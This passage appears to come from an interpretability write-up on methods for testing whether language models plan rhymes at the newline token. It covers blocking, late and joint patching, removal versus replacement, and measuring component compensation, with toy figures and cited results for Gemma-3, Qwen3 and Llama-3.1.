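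The usual way of blocking attention also strengthens the newline route. With weights of 0.6 on the newline, 0.3 on "fright" and 0.1 on everything else, blocking "fright" raises the newline's weight to 0.86. In the second-copy model, a newline contribution of 2 could then become 2.9 even though no backup component was involved. The researcher can avoid this by removing the contribution from "fright" after calculating the weights, but the remaining weights then add up to only 0.7. Both methods put the model in an abnormal state, so it's worth trying both.

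Blocking can also trigger backup mechanisms that respond to missing information, so a model that rhymes well without access to "fright" may be using the newline more than it normally does. An alternative is to let later tokens attend to the word as usual but replace its value with a neutral one, such as an average over first lines with many different rhymes. This keeps the attention weights unchanged at first, although later layers may still react to the missing rhyme.

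Blocking might also miss another source of the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the comma before the newline is a separate token that could carry a copy of the rhyme, and some poems have earlier lines with the same sound. A model that still rhymes after blocking may be using one of these instead of a plan at the newline.

### Editing the rhyme word late, or both positions

The late edit in the toy table changes what later tokens read from the rhyme word but leaves the newline alone. A researcher could try this by patching "fright" only in the upper layers, after the newline has picked up the rhyme, though later tokens could still read the original rhyme from "fright" in the lower layers. A stricter version would reverse the usual newline patch by changing "fright" at every layer and holding the newline, and any comma between the two, at their original values.

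Ma and Rui's single-layer patches of the rhyme word cover part of this test. If a model depended only on the newline and the edit there succeeded, the five runs in the toy table would give 4, −4, −4, 4 and −4. Gemma-3-27B roughly matches the parts of this pattern that Ma and Rui tested, but only after the handoff around layer 30.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, patching the rhyme word redirected many lines at every layer. The later patches should have had no effect on a model that relied only on an intact plan at the newline, so a faulty newline edit can't be the whole explanation in these models. The other three explanations remain, because the late edit gives a negative margin in all of them, but the size of the margin would help distinguish them. The margin should reverse completely, from 4 to −4, if there is no plan at the newline, and be closer to zero if the newline still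 supports the original rhyme.

Editing both positions checks whether the researcher has found all the important sources. If the newline and the rhyme word are the only two, and both edits work, the margin should reverse completely. If a third source contributes $d$ to the original rhyme and doesn't change, then

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} + M_{\text{both}}}{2}$$

For example, a model that goes from 6 to −4 has a third source worth 1 logit. That source could be an earlier rhyme in the poem or the topic of the first line. The same result could also mean that one of the edits fell short, so the calculation can't identify the source by itself.

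Patching the last word at all layers is already close to a joint edit, because the newline attends to the altered word. Patching the newline as well would ensure that it also carries the new rhyme. If that raised the rate well above the 76% that Ma and Rui found in Qwen3-32B, the newline must have kept some of the original rhyme. If the rate stayed the same, the newline might not matter, or the last-word patch might already have changed it fully.

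A joint edit also removes the conflict between the two positions, which makes it useful as a control. If the model still doesn't produce the new rhyme, it may be unable to write a suitable ending to that line, and we shouldn't conclude much from the failure of a newline edit alone. But the joint edit doesn't distinguish a second copy from compensation, because a backup that responds to conflict stays inactive when we edit both positions.

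### Removing a rhyme and replacing it

Another test compares replacing the newline's rhyme with removing it. A researcher could remove it by inserting the average newline state from many different couplets, which sets $n$ to zero in the toy model. In the second-copy row, the margin then falls from 5 to 3, halfway to the 1 that a replacement gives. In the compensation row, the margin also falls halfway, to 2.5, because the backup responds in proportion to the disagreement.

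A backup that responds only to a missing signal would instead supply 5 from the rhyme word once the newline's contribution of 4 was gone, so removal would raise the margin from 4 to 5. Replacing the rhyme wouldn't activate the backup, and the margin would drop to −4. A study that only removed the plan would then find strong compensation, while one that edited the plan would find none. A result far from the halfway point therefore suggests that something responds specifically to missing or conflicting information. It isn't proof, because an average state may be unusual, and the model may not respond evenly to edits of different sizes.

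Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared adding noise to a representation with replacing it in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continued with another number. Adding random noise to the number's representation in one attention head's input lowered the chance of a numerical answer from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing it there with the representation of a different number left the chance at 88.0%. They suggest that this head helps detect that the previous token is a number, and that noise disrupts this detection but a different number doesn't. In a rhyme experiment, a neutral or damaged newline might similarly disrupt the model's representation of the text as verse, and researchers could mistake this for the loss of a planned rhyme.

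Jacopin also ran the two halves of his edit separately, suppressing features for the original rhyme in some runs and injecting a feature for the new one in others. In the main Gemma setup, the number of lines with the poem's own rhyme was:

| Edit at the newline | Lines with the original rhyme, of 720 |
|---|---|
| None | 220 |
| Suppression only | 217 |
| Injection only | 164 |
| Both | 188 |

Injection alone reduced the count by more than chance would explain, though the direction of the change varied between the four poems. Suppression alone made almost no difference, but the suppressed features were already inactive, so this result isn't evidence of strong compensation and doesn't show how the model responds to losing a plan.

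The two halves also don't combine predictably, so we can't find one half's effect by subtracting the other's from the total. In three Qwen3 setups where the edit acted close to the rhyme, injection alone produced 96%, about 33% and about 7% of the full edit's increase factor.

### Recording which components change

The last test doesn't freeze or block anything. A researcher edits the newline, keeps the words of line two fixed, and records how much each component contributes to the margin just before the rhyme. For two candidate words, "night" and "appear", the change in component $i$ is

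$$\Delta C_i = \frac{h_i^{\text{edited}} - h_i^{\text{clean}}}{S} \cdot (u_{\text{night}} - u_{\text{appear}})$$

where $h_i$ is the component's output, $S$ is the final scaling factor from the unedited run, and $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises each word's logit. A negative value means the component now favours "appear" more than before. A positive value means it pushes back toward "night".

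McGrath and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the layers that responded to an ablation. In the toy model with compensation, the newline route changes by −8 and the backup by +5, for a total of −3. Dividing 5 by 8 gives the same compensated share of 62.5% without freezing anything. With a second copy instead, the newline route changes by −4 and the rhyme word's route by 0, because the rhyme word contributes the same amount before and after the edit.

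With thousands of components, many small changes will be positive by chance. Rushing and Nanda found that the largest repairs by individual neurons could add up to much more than the total repair, because other neurons cancelled part of their effect. Adding up all the positive changes would therefore exaggerate compensation. Patching the newline from a couplet with the same rhyme shows roughly how large these incidental changes are, and the researcher can then look for components that change clearly more when the patch comes from a couplet with a different rhyme.

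The method can also miss compensation that happens earlier in the line. If a token in the middle of the line reads "fright" more heavily and weakens the edit, the heads at the end of the line receive a smaller change, and the record shows less transmission but no repair. A single head can also pass on the new rhyme while reading more of the old one from "fright", so its output shows only the net effect of the two. Splitting the head's output by source token would separate the two effects, and repeating the measurements at every token in line two would show where the response starts.

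A positive change doesn't prove that the component preserved the rhyme, since other components might have been enough without it. To test this, the researcher can repeat the edit while freezing only the components suspected of preserving the rhyme. If the margin then turns negative, the edit would have succeeded without their response. If the margin barely moves, either their response was too small to matter or another part of the model compensated for its absence.
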